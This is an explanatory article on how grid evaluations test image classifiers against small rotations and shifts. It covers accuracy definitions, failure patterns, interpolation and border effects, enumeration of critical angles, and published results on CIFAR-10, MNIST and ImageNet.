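# Scattered misclassifications in fine grids of small image rotations and shifts, and what they mean for test coverage

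## What is tested when an image is rotated or shifted slightly

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal numbers come from training on labelled examples. One common way to test a classifier is to rotate or shift a picture slightly and check that the label stays the same, since a cat tilted by one degree is still a cat. The label can change at one small rotation and change back at a slightly larger one. For example, a classifier might label the original photograph "cat", the same photograph rotated by one degree "dog", and the photograph rotated by two degrees "cat" again. The three versions look alike to a person, and nothing about the middle one explains the mistake.

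That case is invented, but real ones exist. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) shows a picture that a standard network labels correctly at most of the rotations tried but labels "airplane" at another. Rotation can also correct a misclassification. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), researchers took images of the digit 8 that a network had failed to recognise and rotated them through a full circle in one-degree steps. The network recognised them at some angles.

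### Scores, labels and the margin

A classifier computes a score for each class, and its label is the class with the highest score. Many networks also pass the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, like probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the label.

The useful quantity for testing is the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The label is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. At 0 degrees, for example, the cat image might score 5.1 for "cat" and 4.3 for the runner-up, "dog", a margin of 0.8. At 1 degree the scores might be 4.6 and 4.8, a margin of −0.2, and at 2 degrees they might be 5.0 and 4.4, a margin of 0.6.

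The labels alone show a sudden failure and a sudden recovery. The margins show a smaller change, from just above zero to just below it and back. But the labels would be the same if the margin went from 6 to −4 and back to 6 over the same two degrees, so the scores are worth keeping too.

### What a rotation or a shift does to the picture

To a computer a picture is a grid of numbers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe the combined operation with three settings: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. If (u, v) is the position of a pixel measured from the centre of the picture, its new position (u′, v′) is

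u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Rotating a small image by one degree moves its contents very little. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs for testing classifiers, uses images of 32 by 32 pixels. A pixel at the middle of one edge is 16 pixels from the centre, so the rotation moves it by 0.28 of a pixel, while a corner moves by 0.39 of a pixel. In an image 299 pixels wide, the middle of an edge moves by about 2.6 pixels.

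Small rotations and shifts mostly move pixels to fractional positions, which a pixel grid doesn't have, so the software uses interpolation to calculate new values from nearby original pixels. Engstrom and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, in which each new value is a weighted average of the four nearest original values. A half-pixel shift needs this averaging, but a shift of exactly one pixel doesn't. Rotations and shifts also push part of the picture out of the frame and leave empty space elsewhere, which Engstrom and colleagues fill with black.

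A rotation that a person can barely see may change nearly every pixel value the classifier receives. Images that differ by only a small angle are therefore not necessarily close in pixel values, and this causes much of the trouble with small rotations.

None of this requires an attacker. Much of the research on classifier mistakes concerns adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error, often by adjusting pixels one by one in ways no camera would. Rotations and shifts are more ordinary. Engstrom and colleagues note that objects in the real world do not always appear perfectly centred. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) makes a similar point about angles: a rotation of 10 degrees can easily come from a tilted camera or from something that has moved the object. A bracket that sags slightly, or a parcel that lands crooked on a conveyor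 belt, is enough. (Turning a finished picture in software is only a stand-in for tilting the camera. The tilted camera records the scene afresh, and leaves no black corners.)

### The parameter space and the grid

The parameter space is the set of all combinations of rotation angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift that the tester allows. Each combination produces one transformed image from a given original. The space is three-dimensional, like a box whose sides are the ranges of the angle and the two shifts.

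The box holds infinitely many settings, so a tester usually picks a finite number of them. A grid evaluation tests the classifier at every point of a regular grid laid over each image's parameter space. The distance between neighbouring grid points, in degrees or pixels, is the grid step. For CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They tried 31 equally spaced angles and 5 shifts along each axis, which makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of every picture. This is feasible because only three settings vary. A grid over every possible change to every pixel would have far too many points to test.

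A failing point is a setting at which the classifier gives the wrong label. The failure rate can mean either the share of tested grid points that fail, which can be counted, or the share of all settings in the parameter space that fail, which can only be estimated from the grid. If 31 of the 775 versions of a picture get the wrong label, the failure rate on the grid is 4 percent. The rate over the whole parameter space is probably close to that, but how close depends on how the classifier behaves between the grid points.

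### Three accuracies that are easy to mix up

Reports of such tests contain several percentages, all called accuracy. An invented example shows how they differ. Five pictures are each tested at the same five angles, with no shifts. Picture B is the cat from the beginning.

| Picture | −2° | −1° | 0° | 1° | 2° | Correct angles | Correct at every angle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right | 5 of 5 | yes |
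| B | right | right | right | wrong | right | 4 of 5 | no |
| C | right | wrong | right | right | right | 4 of 5 | no |
| D | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 3 of 5 | no |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 2 of 5 | no |

Accuracy on the original images is measured only on the 0° column, where the classifier labels four of the five pictures correctly, so it is 80 percent. Average accuracy over transformed images is measured on all 25 cells, of which 18 are correct, so it is 72 percent. Grid accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly at every point of the grid. Only picture A meets this condition, so grid accuracy is 20 percent.

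The gap between 72 and 20 arises because a single failing point removes one fifth of a picture's contribution to the average but all of its contribution to grid accuracy. A few failures spread over many pictures can therefore lower grid accuracy sharply while lowering the average only slightly. The gap can be wider in practice. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, Engstrom and colleagues measured accuracy of 92.6 percent on the original pictures, 60.9 percent under random rotations and shifts, and 2.8 percent on the grid.

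Which figure matters depends on the use. Average accuracy is enough for sorting holiday photographs, but grid accuracy is more relevant if an error at a single angle can cause an accident. Adding points to a grid can lower grid accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, so a grid accuracy figure means little unless the grid is also reported.

None of the three figures shows where the failures lie. Picture D fails at two adjacent angles, 1° and 2°. If it failed at −2° and 1° instead, with correct labels in between, all three accuracies would stay the same. Yet a tester would probably draw different conclusions from the two cases, because only the adjacent failures suggest that the classifier performs badly once the picture is turned far enough to the right.

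### Blocks, strips and points

Software testers studied how failures are arranged long before anyone applied the idea to image classifiers. They call the set of all inputs a program can accept its input domain, and the arrangement of failing inputs within it the failure pattern. The usual vocabulary goes back to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 1996), which, according to *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009), sorted failure patterns into three kinds. In a block pattern, the failing inputs form one compact region. In a strip pattern, they form one long, thin region. In a point pattern, they are scattered through the domain without touching.

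*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) illustrates each of the three patterns with a short program that reads two whole numbers, X and Y, and computes a third.

- **Block.** When X and Y both lie between 0 and 10, the program should return 2X but returns X. Every failure sits inside one small square.
- **Strip.** The program should switch formulas above Y = 1, but the programmer wrote 0. Inputs with Y = 1 get the wrong formula whatever X is, so the failures form a line right across the domain.
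- **Point.** When X and Y are both multiples of 4, the program should add them but subtracts. It fails at (4, 4) and again at (4, 8), and every neighbour of those points is fine because it goes through a different, correct formula.

The last program fails on roughly one input in sixteen, but a tester could still check (3, 4), (5, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 5), see four correct answers, and wrongly conclude that (4, 4) is safe. The failures are scattered but perfectly regular, and anyone who reads the code can predict them.

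Chan and colleagues argued that blocks and strips are much more common than points, and the limited evidence from conventional numerical programs mostly agrees. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, includes a study with Paul Ammann that amounts to an early grid evaluation. They varied two inputs to faulty programs that process radar tracks over a uniform grid and held the other inputs fixed. In the failure regions they plotted, every grid point inside the boundary failed, so the regions were "solid rather than diffuse", at least at the resolution of the scan. The resolution matters because one region needed a grid step of 0.000001, while the other needed only 0.2. On the coarser grid, the smaller region would have appeared as a single failing point or, more likely, not at all.

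Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied two programs designed to decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. For each defect, Bishop plotted two-dimensional slices of the input space around a known failure. All 30 defects filled connected regions, many of them angular and elongated. The programs were fairly simple, as Bishop acknowledges, and many of the defects were large ones found during development, so the sample may overstate the support for the theory.

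Bishop also explains why failures should be expected to cluster. A program is a chain of functions, and a fault in one of them, such as a wrong entry in a table, usually spoils a continuous range of values. If the functions before and after it are smooth, that range corresponds to a continuous region of inputs that cause failures. But if the earlier functions jump, or rise and fall, so that many different inputs produce the same value, one small internal error can map back to several separate regions. A deep neural network is a long chain of functions that can rise and fall this way, and it has no single faulty line. Bishop was not writing about networks, but the argument gives little reason to assume that their failures must form one continuous region.

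### The inference from tested to untested inputs

Clustering matters because testers rely on it, often without saying so. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* that an input's neighbours will probably give the same result as the input itself, whether it passes or fails. This lets testers draw conclusions about an endless number of inputs from a finite number of tests. They use the same idea when they divide inputs into equivalence classes, sets that they expect the program to treat alike, and test one member of each.

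In the cat example, the classifier is right at rotations of 0 and 2 degrees but wrong at 1 degree. The two correct results would be good evidence about 1 degree if failures came in blocks several degrees wide, but they are much weaker evidence if failures can occur at single points. The grid that Engstrom and colleagues used has a step of two degrees, so it would miss this mistake and could count the cat as correctly classified throughout.

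When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles at which a network mislabelled each of 50 photographs, the failing angles did not form one unbroken stretch. The failures may still fall into a few separate intervals rather than isolated points, and intervals would be much easier for a tester to work with. But the result casts doubt on the inference that a network that labels an image correctly at one setting will also do so at the next. If that inference is unreliable, it is unclear what a tester can conclude about the angles and shifts that nobody tried.

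## Choosing the transformation, the range and the grid step

The way a tester builds the grid partly determines what they can conclude about untested angles and shifts. Two testers can both report "rotations of up to 30 degrees" and still give the classifier quite different images, because their software calculates pixel values or fills the empty corners differently.

### Moving the pixels

The formula for u′ and v′ given earlier rotates a pixel about the centre of the picture and then shifts it. If the software shifted first, the rotation would turn the shift as well. At 30 degrees, a sideways shift of 24 pixels would become about 21 pixels sideways and 12 pixels up or down.

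Image software mostly runs the formula backwards. For each position (u′, v′) in the new picture, it calculates the position (u, v) that the content comes from:

u = (u′ − δu) cos θ + (v′ − δv) sin θ

v = −(u′ − δu) sin θ + (v′ − δv) cos θ

Working backwards from each position in the new picture gives every position a value. If we instead work forwards and round each pixel to the nearest position, two pixels (but never more) can land on the same position and leave another with nothing, as Nouvel and Rémila point out in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*.

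### Interpolation

Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the original pixel closest to (u, v), while bilinear interpolation averages the surrounding four. If (u, v) lies a fraction a of the way from one column to the next and a fraction b of the way from one row to the next, the new value is

(1 − a)(1 − b)P + a(1 − b)Q + (1 − a)bR + abS

where P and Q are the upper two pixels and R and S the lower two, from left to right.

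The averaging blurs fine detail by an amount that depends on the fractional part of the shift. In a row of one-pixel stripes with values 0, 200, 0, 200, a shift of one whole pixel leaves the stripes as sharp as before. A quarter-pixel shift turns them into 50 and 150, which halves the contrast, and a half-pixel shift turns every pixel into 100, so the stripes vanish. The blog post *image interpolation fighting fade part 1* (2017) also treats half a pixel as the worst case. Coarser detail loses much less contrast. DSPRelated's *Linear Interpolation Frequency Response* shows that linear interpolation weakens frequencies near half the sampling rate, which are the finest patterns a pixel grid can hold.

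This affects a grid that many researchers use. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues tried shifts of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels along each axis, and the two 1.5-pixel shifts are exactly the worst case for blur. Even without rotation, 16 of the 25 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift blur the picture along at least one axis. A wrong label at 1.5 pixels could therefore come from the blur rather than the movement. Under rotation, the fractional part of the shift varies from pixel to pixel, so some parts of the picture are blurrier than others.

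Nearest-neighbour interpolation adds no blur, but it makes slanted lines jagged and ignores very small movements. In a 32-pixel image, such as those in CIFAR-10, no pixel moves far enough to round to a new position until the angle reaches about 1.8 degrees, so a one-degree rotation leaves the image unchanged. If a classifier is right on a CIFAR-10 image at zero degrees and wrong at one degree, the rotation must have used bilinear interpolation or something similar. In a 299-pixel image, the first change comes at about 0.2 degrees.

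*Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021), a study of small smooth distortions of images, compares bilinear interpolation with a smoother, bell-shaped averaging. The choice affected the results only when the distortions were very small. This suggests that it may matter less for large rotations, but a fine grid is meant to test very small movements. The interpolation rule can matter even after training. In tests on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) reports that networks trained against bilinear rotations remained more vulnerable to nearest-neighbour ones. A good result under one interpolation rule is therefore weak evidence about another.

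*Increasing the Accuracy of a Neural Network Using Frequency Selective Mesh-to-Grid Resampling* (2022) notes that almost every pipeline already interpolates when it resizes the picture, because most networks need an input of fixed size. Rotation is often a second interpolation step, and shrinking a large photograph before rotating it gives different pixels from rotating it first. Rotating first is closer to what a tilted camera would record, because the rotation then works on the full detail. A tester who wants others to be able to repeat the evaluation should state the order of the two steps as well as the interpolation rule.

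### Filling the border

A shift of 3 pixels along both axes pushes 18 percent of a 32-pixel image out of the frame and leaves an equal area empty. The common choices are to fill the gap with black, to fill it with a mirror image of the picture's edge, or to enlarge the canvas beforehand so that nothing leaves the frame.

Filling the empty borders with black is simplest, but it adds hard dark edges that no camera would produce. These edges also reveal how the picture was transformed. Yang and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate a picture's rotation and shift, and recognised that it could infer both from the black edges, so they repeated the test with mirrored borders.

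Mirrored borders look more natural than black ones, though they can duplicate part of an object. Networks adapt to the border they see in training. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures with black borders. These networks lost about a third of their grid accuracy when the test used mirrored borders, and networks trained on mirrored borders did worse on black ones. Mixing the two in training removed most of the difference. A tester who changes the border rule between training and testing is therefore partly measuring the effect of unfamiliar borders.

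Enlarging the canvas keeps the whole picture when it is rotated or shifted. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) adds 8 black pixels on every side and allows shifts of up to 8 pixels. *Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a rotationally symmetric model* (2022) adds a margin wide enough to hold the whole picture after rotation. A square picture N pixels wide, turned by θ, fits in a square of width N(cos θ + sin θ). For 32 pixels and 30 degrees, that is about 44 pixels, and allowing shifts of up to 3 pixels either way brings it to 50.

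Padding the images keeps rotations and shifts from cutting off content, but a network built for 32-pixel images was not trained on 50-pixel images that are mostly margin. Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on padded images for this test, so the classifiers were not quite the same as the originals. Accuracy still fell steeply on the grid, which suggests that lost content is not the main cause of the failures.

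Border rules also affect how smoothly the image changes. With bilinear interpolation, a and b change gradually with the angle, and so do the pixel values. But *TSS* (2020), a paper on proving that classifiers withstand such transformations, defines every position outside the picture as black, so a pixel turns black abruptly when its source position moves just past the edge. Padding the picture with black before rotating it removes this jump, because interpolation then blends the edge pixels with the black margin.

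### When the original label still holds

A grid evaluation counts every prediction that differs from the original image's label as a failure, so the range has to stop before the transformation changes the true label. For example, a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, and the evaluation would count the correct prediction of 9 as a failure.

Nobody has a precise rule for how far to rotate or shift an image. Engstrom and colleagues wanted the transformed picture to look similar to the original to a human viewer, and chose 30 degrees for rotations and roughly 10 percent of the image width for shifts as reasonable limits. They concede that a rigorous definition of visual similarity would require a formal account of human perception. Yang and colleagues suggest showing people rotated pictures and measuring the range of angles over which they label them correctly without slowing down. This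 seems sensible because people may start to hesitate well before they make mistakes, though the measurement would have to be repeated for each kind of picture. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Yang and colleagues judge that every digit keeps its label up to 30 degrees.

Rotation is measured from each picture's original orientation, which may not be upright. If a photographer held the camera 15 degrees off level, a further 30 degrees tilts the scene by 45. A shift can also remove the evidence for the label. Moving a 299-pixel photograph by 24 pixels can push a small bird near the edge out of the frame, so "bird" is no longer a fair answer to expect. It is worth checking a few dozen pictures at the extreme corners of the parameter space before counting misclassifications.

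The range should also suit the intended use. A camera bolted to a factory wall may never tilt by more than 2 degrees. Testing rotations of up to 30 degrees would put most of the grid points on images that will never occur, and too few in the range that matters.

### Judging the grid step

Whether a step of two degrees is fine or coarse depends on the size of the image. A rotation moves the pixel at the middle of an edge by about

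(half the image width) × (angle in degrees) × π/180

and moves a corner about 1.4 times as far. The result is in pixels, so a tester can compare it directly with the shift step.

Engstrom and colleagues used a 775-point grid, which Yang and colleagues adopted. Neighbouring angles in this grid are always 2 degrees apart, but the distance between neighbouring shifts depends on the image size.

| | 32-pixel image | 299-pixel image |
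|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring shifts | 1.5 pixels | 12 pixels |
| Movement at mid-edge for one 2° step | 0.56 pixels | 5.2 pixels |
| Movement at a corner for one 2° step | 0.79 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Angle step that moves mid-edge by 1 pixel | 3.6° | 0.38° |

On the small images, the angle steps are fairly fine, since nothing moves by a whole pixel from one angle to the next, but the shift steps are coarser. On the large images both are coarse, because a movement of 12 pixels is enough to carry an eye or a small wheel clear of where it was, and the grid has no point in between.

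Making the large grid finer quickly increases the number of versions of each picture to test, because every angle is combined with every pair of horizontal and vertical shifts. For each step to move the middle of an edge by about one pixel, a 299-pixel image needs 158 angles and 49 shifts along each axis. This gives 158 × 49 × 49 = 379,358 versions of each picture, nearly 500 times the large grid's 775. Halving all three steps multiplies the number of points by roughly eight.

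Worst-case accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly at every setting in the parameter space. Any failure found on a coarse grid is real, but the grid can miss others, so grid accuracy is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

A finer grid gives some idea of how far the real figure is below that limit. Yang and colleagues repeated some tests with 75 angles and 10 shifts per axis, or 7,500 points, and grid accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point on SVHN and by 1.3 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. They concluded that 775 points were enough for their purposes. But all the images were 32 pixels wide and all the networks had been trained on rotated and shifted images, so the result may not hold for 299-pixel images or for networks with ordinary training.

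If the coarse and fine grids are both evenly spaced over the same range, they share only 12 points, and the fine grid leaves out the unshifted image because ten evenly spaced values from −3 to 3 skip zero. The fine grid could therefore miss some failures found on the coarse one. Keeping the old points and adding new ones between them avoids this. *Alias-Free Convnets* reports accuracy for several grid sizes, so a reader can see whether it is still falling. But even if accuracy has levelled off, there could still be a narrow failure between points. Ruling one out requires either a mathematical bound on how fast the scores can change or a way to test every image that can occur.

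### Listing every distinct image

With nearest-neighbour interpolation, it is sometimes feasible to test every image a transformation can produce. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool called VeriVis that does this. There are infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees, but rounding makes most of them produce the same image as their neighbours. VeriVis lists the angles at which the image changes, which Pei and colleagues call critical values, and tests the images on either side of them.

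The angles follow from simple geometry. As the picture turns, a pixel at (i, j), measured from the centre, travels along a circle. Rounding keeps it at the same position until the circle crosses a line halfway between two columns or two rows. Call the crossing point (i′, j′). The angle c between the starting point and the crossing point comes from the dot product, which for any two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

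ii′ + jj′ = √(i² + j²) × √(i′² + j′²) × cos c

Rotation doesn't change the distance from the centre, so both square roots are equal, and

c = arccos[(ii′ + jj′) / (i² + j²)]

The formula in the paper has ij + i′j′ in place of ii′ + jj′, which must be a misprint. For a pixel that starts at (1, 0) and crosses at (√3/2, 1/2), the printed formula gives 64 degrees, although the pixel has turned by only 30.

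An image of 3 by 3 pixels is small enough to work through by hand. The centre pixel never moves. The edge pixel at (1, 0) first meets a halfway line at (0.866, 0.5), so c = arccos 0.866 = 30 degrees. The corner pixel at (1, 1) first meets a halfway line at (0.5, 1.323), so c = arccos(1.823 / 2) = 24.3 degrees. By symmetry, the other edge and corner pixels change at the same two angles, and no pixel changes again before 60 degrees.

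| Rotation | Corner pixel (1, 1) rounds to | Edge pixel (1, 0) rounds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 24.3° | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 24.3° to 30° | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 30° to 45° | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Turning the other way gives two more images, so the range from −45 to 45 degrees contains only five distinct images. Testing at −40, −27, 0, 27 and 40 degrees covers all of them. An evenly spaced grid at −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 degrees also has five points but covers only three, because −20, 0 and 20 all return the original image.

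Between 24.3 and 30 degrees, the corner pixel moves to (0, 1) while the edge pixel is still there, so the two collide. Software that works backwards from the output image has no collision, but it copies the edge pixel twice and drops the corner. The output changes at the same angles with both methods. Testing an angle inside each interval is safest, because at exactly 24.3 degrees a tiny rounding error in the software would determine which image comes out.

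The critical angles depend on the size of the image and not on what it shows, so one list serves for every picture of that size and for any classifier. VeriVis also needs no access to the inside of the classifier. The result is a real guarantee for the picture tested: if the label is right for every image on the list, it is right for every angle in the range. (Pei and colleagues compare each label with the one the classifier gave the original picture, not with the true label. A picture that was wrong from the start and stays wrong in the same way would pass, so a tester who wants to count failing points has to check the true label too.)

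### How many images there are

The number of critical angles grows quickly with image size. For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, Pei and colleagues' results table gives a maximum of 95,496 for a 224-pixel image and 225,552 for a 299-pixel image. Their introduction gives 95,496 for 299 pixels, which is probably a mistake.

A rough calculation supports the table. When a picture N pixels wide turns by a small angle Δ (in radians), a pixel at (i, j) moves about |j|Δ sideways and |i|Δ up or down, and it crosses about one halfway line for each pixel of movement. All N² pixels together make about N³Δ/2 crossings. Nouvel and Rémila show that pixels a quarter-turn apart cross together in groups of four, so the crossings happen at about N³Δ/8 different angles. For a range of 4 degrees (0.0698 radians), the estimate is 98,000 at 224 pixels and 233,000 at 299, both within 4 percent of the table.

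The estimated number grows with the cube of the image width. Pei and colleagues state a looser limit, the square of the number of pixels, which is the fourth power of the width.

At 299 pixels, the critical angles are on average 0.00002 degrees apart. The 775-point grid has only three angles in the same range, −2, 0 and 2 degrees. An ordinary grid evaluation therefore misses most of the images that small rotations of a 299-pixel picture can produce, although many of them differ by only a few pixels. Testing them all is feasible for rotation alone. Pei and colleagues did so with VGG-19, a large network at the time, in about 12 minutes per picture on a laptop with a graphics card, and found many angles at which the label changed.

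### Why the count fails under bilinear interpolation

The method relies on rotation moving pixel values without mixing them, but bilinear interpolation does mix them. Its weights a and b change with every change of angle, however small, so almost every angle gives a slightly different image, and there are no intervals of angles over which the image stays the same.

Rounding the results to whole brightness levels from 0 to 255 would make the number of images finite again, but much larger. If two neighbouring pixels differ by 20 levels, a pixel moving from one to the other changes in about 20 steps instead of one. The angles at which it changes would also depend on the brightness of its neighbours. Pixels a quarter-turn apart would therefore no longer change together, and the tester would need a new list of angles for every picture. Many pipelines skip this rounding and pass fractional values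 to the network.

A VeriVis result therefore doesn't carry over to the bilinear images that Engstrom et al. and Yang et al. tested. A tester who wants to check every possible image has to accept jagged images instead of smoother ones.

### Adding shifts to rotations

For combined changes, Pei and colleagues pair every critical value of one transformation with every critical value of the other. Their 10-pixel limit on shifts gives at most 400 values. Pairing these with 95,496 angles produces about 38 million images from one 224-pixel picture. At the 5.9 milliseconds per image they measured for VGG-19, the test would take about two and a half days. Their own combined tests used blurring, brightness and shifts, but not rotation.

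Even 38 million is enough only if every shift is a whole number of pixels. Fractional shifts change which pixels round up and which round down, and each such shift can alter the list of critical angles. In *Combinatorial structure of rigid transformations in 2D digital images*, Ngo, Kenmochi and colleagues (2013) worked out how many distinct results are possible when rotations and shifts vary together. The number grows with up to the ninth power of the image width, compared with the third power for rotation alone. Doubling the width can therefore multiply the number by about 500, compared with 8 for rotation alone.

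The 3 by 3 image has three distinct versions between 0 and 45 degrees. When Ngo and colleagues also allowed shifts of up to half a pixel in each direction, it had 231. For a 9 by 9 image, they counted 457,270,393 distinct transformations over the full range of angles and shifts, and a CIFAR-10 image is more than three times as wide.

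## What grid evaluations have found

Nobody can test every combination of rotation and shift, even for one CIFAR-10 image, so published evaluations use coarse grids, random samples, or fine steps along one setting at a time. They consistently show that modest rotations and shifts often change the predicted label, but they show much less about where in the range of rotations and shifts the failures lie.

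### Grid accuracy of standard networks

The best-known figures come from Engstrom and colleagues, whose paper circulated in 2017 and appeared at a conference in 2019. They tested ordinary networks of the time on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide), and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). All three tests used the 775-point grid. The team also ran the grid's 25 shifts without rotation and its 31 rotations without shifts.

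| Accuracy (percent) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Grid of shifts only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Grid of rotations only | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Full grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On MNIST, many failures appear only when a rotation and a shift are combined. The network misclassifies 10.2 percent of digits somewhere on the shift grid, 29.0 percent somewhere on the rotation grid, and 74.0 percent somewhere on the full grid, which combines the two. At most 39.2 percent of digits can fail under a tested shift or rotation alone, so at least a third of all digits fail only under a combination, and testing the two transformations separately would miss those failures.

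The ImageNet network kept about 41 percent of its original accuracy on the grid, while the CIFAR-10 network kept 3 percent, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. Part of the difference may come from the random crops that are standard in ImageNet training. Training without them lowered the ImageNet network's absolute accuracy on the grid to 16.5 percent.

Training a network to withstand small pixel-by-pixel changes did little to help it classify rotated and shifted images correctly. Such a network had a grid accuracy of 1.2 percent on MNIST, far below the standard network's, and 6.0 percent on CIFAR-10.

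All of these networks are old, and nobody should read the 2.8 percent as a description of current classifiers.

### How many settings fail for each picture

A grid accuracy of 2.8 percent could result from one failing setting per picture or from five hundred, so Engstrom and colleagues also counted the failing grid points for each picture. The network misclassified most pictures at only a few grid points, but it misclassified a sizeable minority at a fifth of the grid or more. On MNIST, this minority made up about 10 percent of the digits that the network originally recognised, and each of these digits had at least 155 failing settings.

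The accuracies in the table allow a rough check for CIFAR-10. Random rotations and shifts produced a wrong label 39.1 percent of the time. Pictures that were already misclassified before being moved can account for at most 7.4 points of this. The other 31.7 points must come almost entirely from the 89.8 percent of test pictures that were classified correctly at first but failed somewhere on the grid. Dividing 31.7 by 89.8 gives 35 percent, so on average such a picture fails over more than a third of the parameter space.

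The same calculation gives at least 28 percent for ImageNet but only about 7 percent for MNIST. The sharp drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore due in large part to pictures that are misclassified at many grid points, because a few stray errors per picture could not have lowered the random accuracy so far.

In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) applied random rotations of up to 30 degrees and random shifts of up to 3 pixels to each picture. They then measured the share of each picture's versions, including the original, that the network labelled correctly. They call this share neighbour accuracy, although a "neighbour" can be any version in the range, including one far from the original.

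For networks trained on CIFAR-10, 42 percent of test pictures had a neighbour accuracy (the share of sampled rotations and shifts classified correctly) below 0.75, and 20 percent were below 0.50. An average over all pictures does not show this spread.

Much of the spread in neighbour accuracy seems to depend on the picture. Zhong and colleagues trained three network designs on each collection. For 60 percent of pictures in CIFAR-10 and 81 percent in SVHN, a collection of house numbers, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two designs. This is a loose test, since any picture that scores between 0.8 and 1 on every network passes, but it suggests that the designs often do badly on the same pictures.

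The network's confidence in the original picture was a poor predictor of errors on rotated and shifted copies. Zhong and colleagues flagged every picture whose top score fell below a cut-off. For one CIFAR-10 network, this caught 1,218 of the roughly 5,100 pictures with a neighbour accuracy below 0.75. The network had classified many of the missed pictures correctly and with high confidence in their original position.

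### One wrong label or several

In Zhong and colleagues' study, the network labelled one CIFAR-10 bird an airplane, a cat and a dog at three different rotations. If rotation simply moved an image from one class towards another, most of the image's wrong labels would be the same.

They measured this variety with the Simpson index,

λ = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

where each p is the share of a picture's versions that receive a particular label. If every version gets the same label, λ is 1. The more evenly the versions spread over different labels, the lower it falls.

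The bird had a neighbour accuracy of 0.49 and a λ of 0.36. With only one wrong label, λ would have been 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.50. With two, it would have been at least 0.37, the value when both are equally common, so the bird must have had at least three wrong labels.

Across all nine combinations of network and picture collection, λ and neighbour accuracy rose and fell together, with rank correlations from 0.85 to 0.98 (1 would mean that both rank the pictures identically). Zhong and colleagues conclude that networks spread the versions of fragile pictures over more classes. The correlation partly follows from the formula, though. The share of correct labels is one of the p values, so a picture with 95 percent correct versions has a λ of at least 0.90 however varied its few errors are. The bird is better evidence than the correlation, but it is a single example.

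In apparent contrast, Pei and colleagues found that the number of violations dropped sharply when they accepted either of the two labels that scored highest on the original picture. Accepting a third or fourth label made less difference. Many of the changes must therefore have been from the top label to the runner-up.

The two findings may both be right. Pei and colleagues rotated pictures by at most 2 degrees, and after such a small change, the class ranked second on the original picture is the obvious candidate to become the top prediction. A 25-degree rotation changes the picture much more, so a different class may have moved into second place.

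### Maps of the failing angles

The closest thing to a published map of rotation failures is Engstrom and colleagues' chart of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, which has one row per picture and marks the failing angles in red. They describe the set of failing angles as "nonconvex and not contiguous" and include similar charts for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

For angles on a line, both terms mean only that the failures form more than one stretch, which can be true of an orderly pattern. If a network labels a picture correctly from −18 to 18 degrees and wrongly everywhere beyond, the failing angles form two separate stretches and are therefore not contiguous, but a tester could describe them with two numbers.

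Engstrom and colleagues also call the sets "highly" non-convex, which suggests more breaks than that. They do not report how many separate stretches each picture has or how long they are. When the tested angles are 2 degrees apart, a single red mark could mean that the model fails at one exact angle or across a stretch almost 4 degrees wide.

Engstrom and colleagues also tried to find failures by gradient search. The search starts at a random rotation and shift and computes how a small change in each setting would affect the network's loss, a number that rises as the true label becomes less probable. It then moves a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and repeats. They allowed 200 moves, each 1 percent of the range.

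This method works well for pixel-by-pixel attacks but worked badly here, leaving accuracy at 79.8 percent on MNIST, 62.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 63.1 percent on ImageNet. Measured by the drop in accuracy, it caused failures in only 27 to 33 percent as many pictures as the grid did.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few images against the angle and the sideways shift. The plots had many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops at the top, even if the loss there is too low for the label to change. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction to follow.

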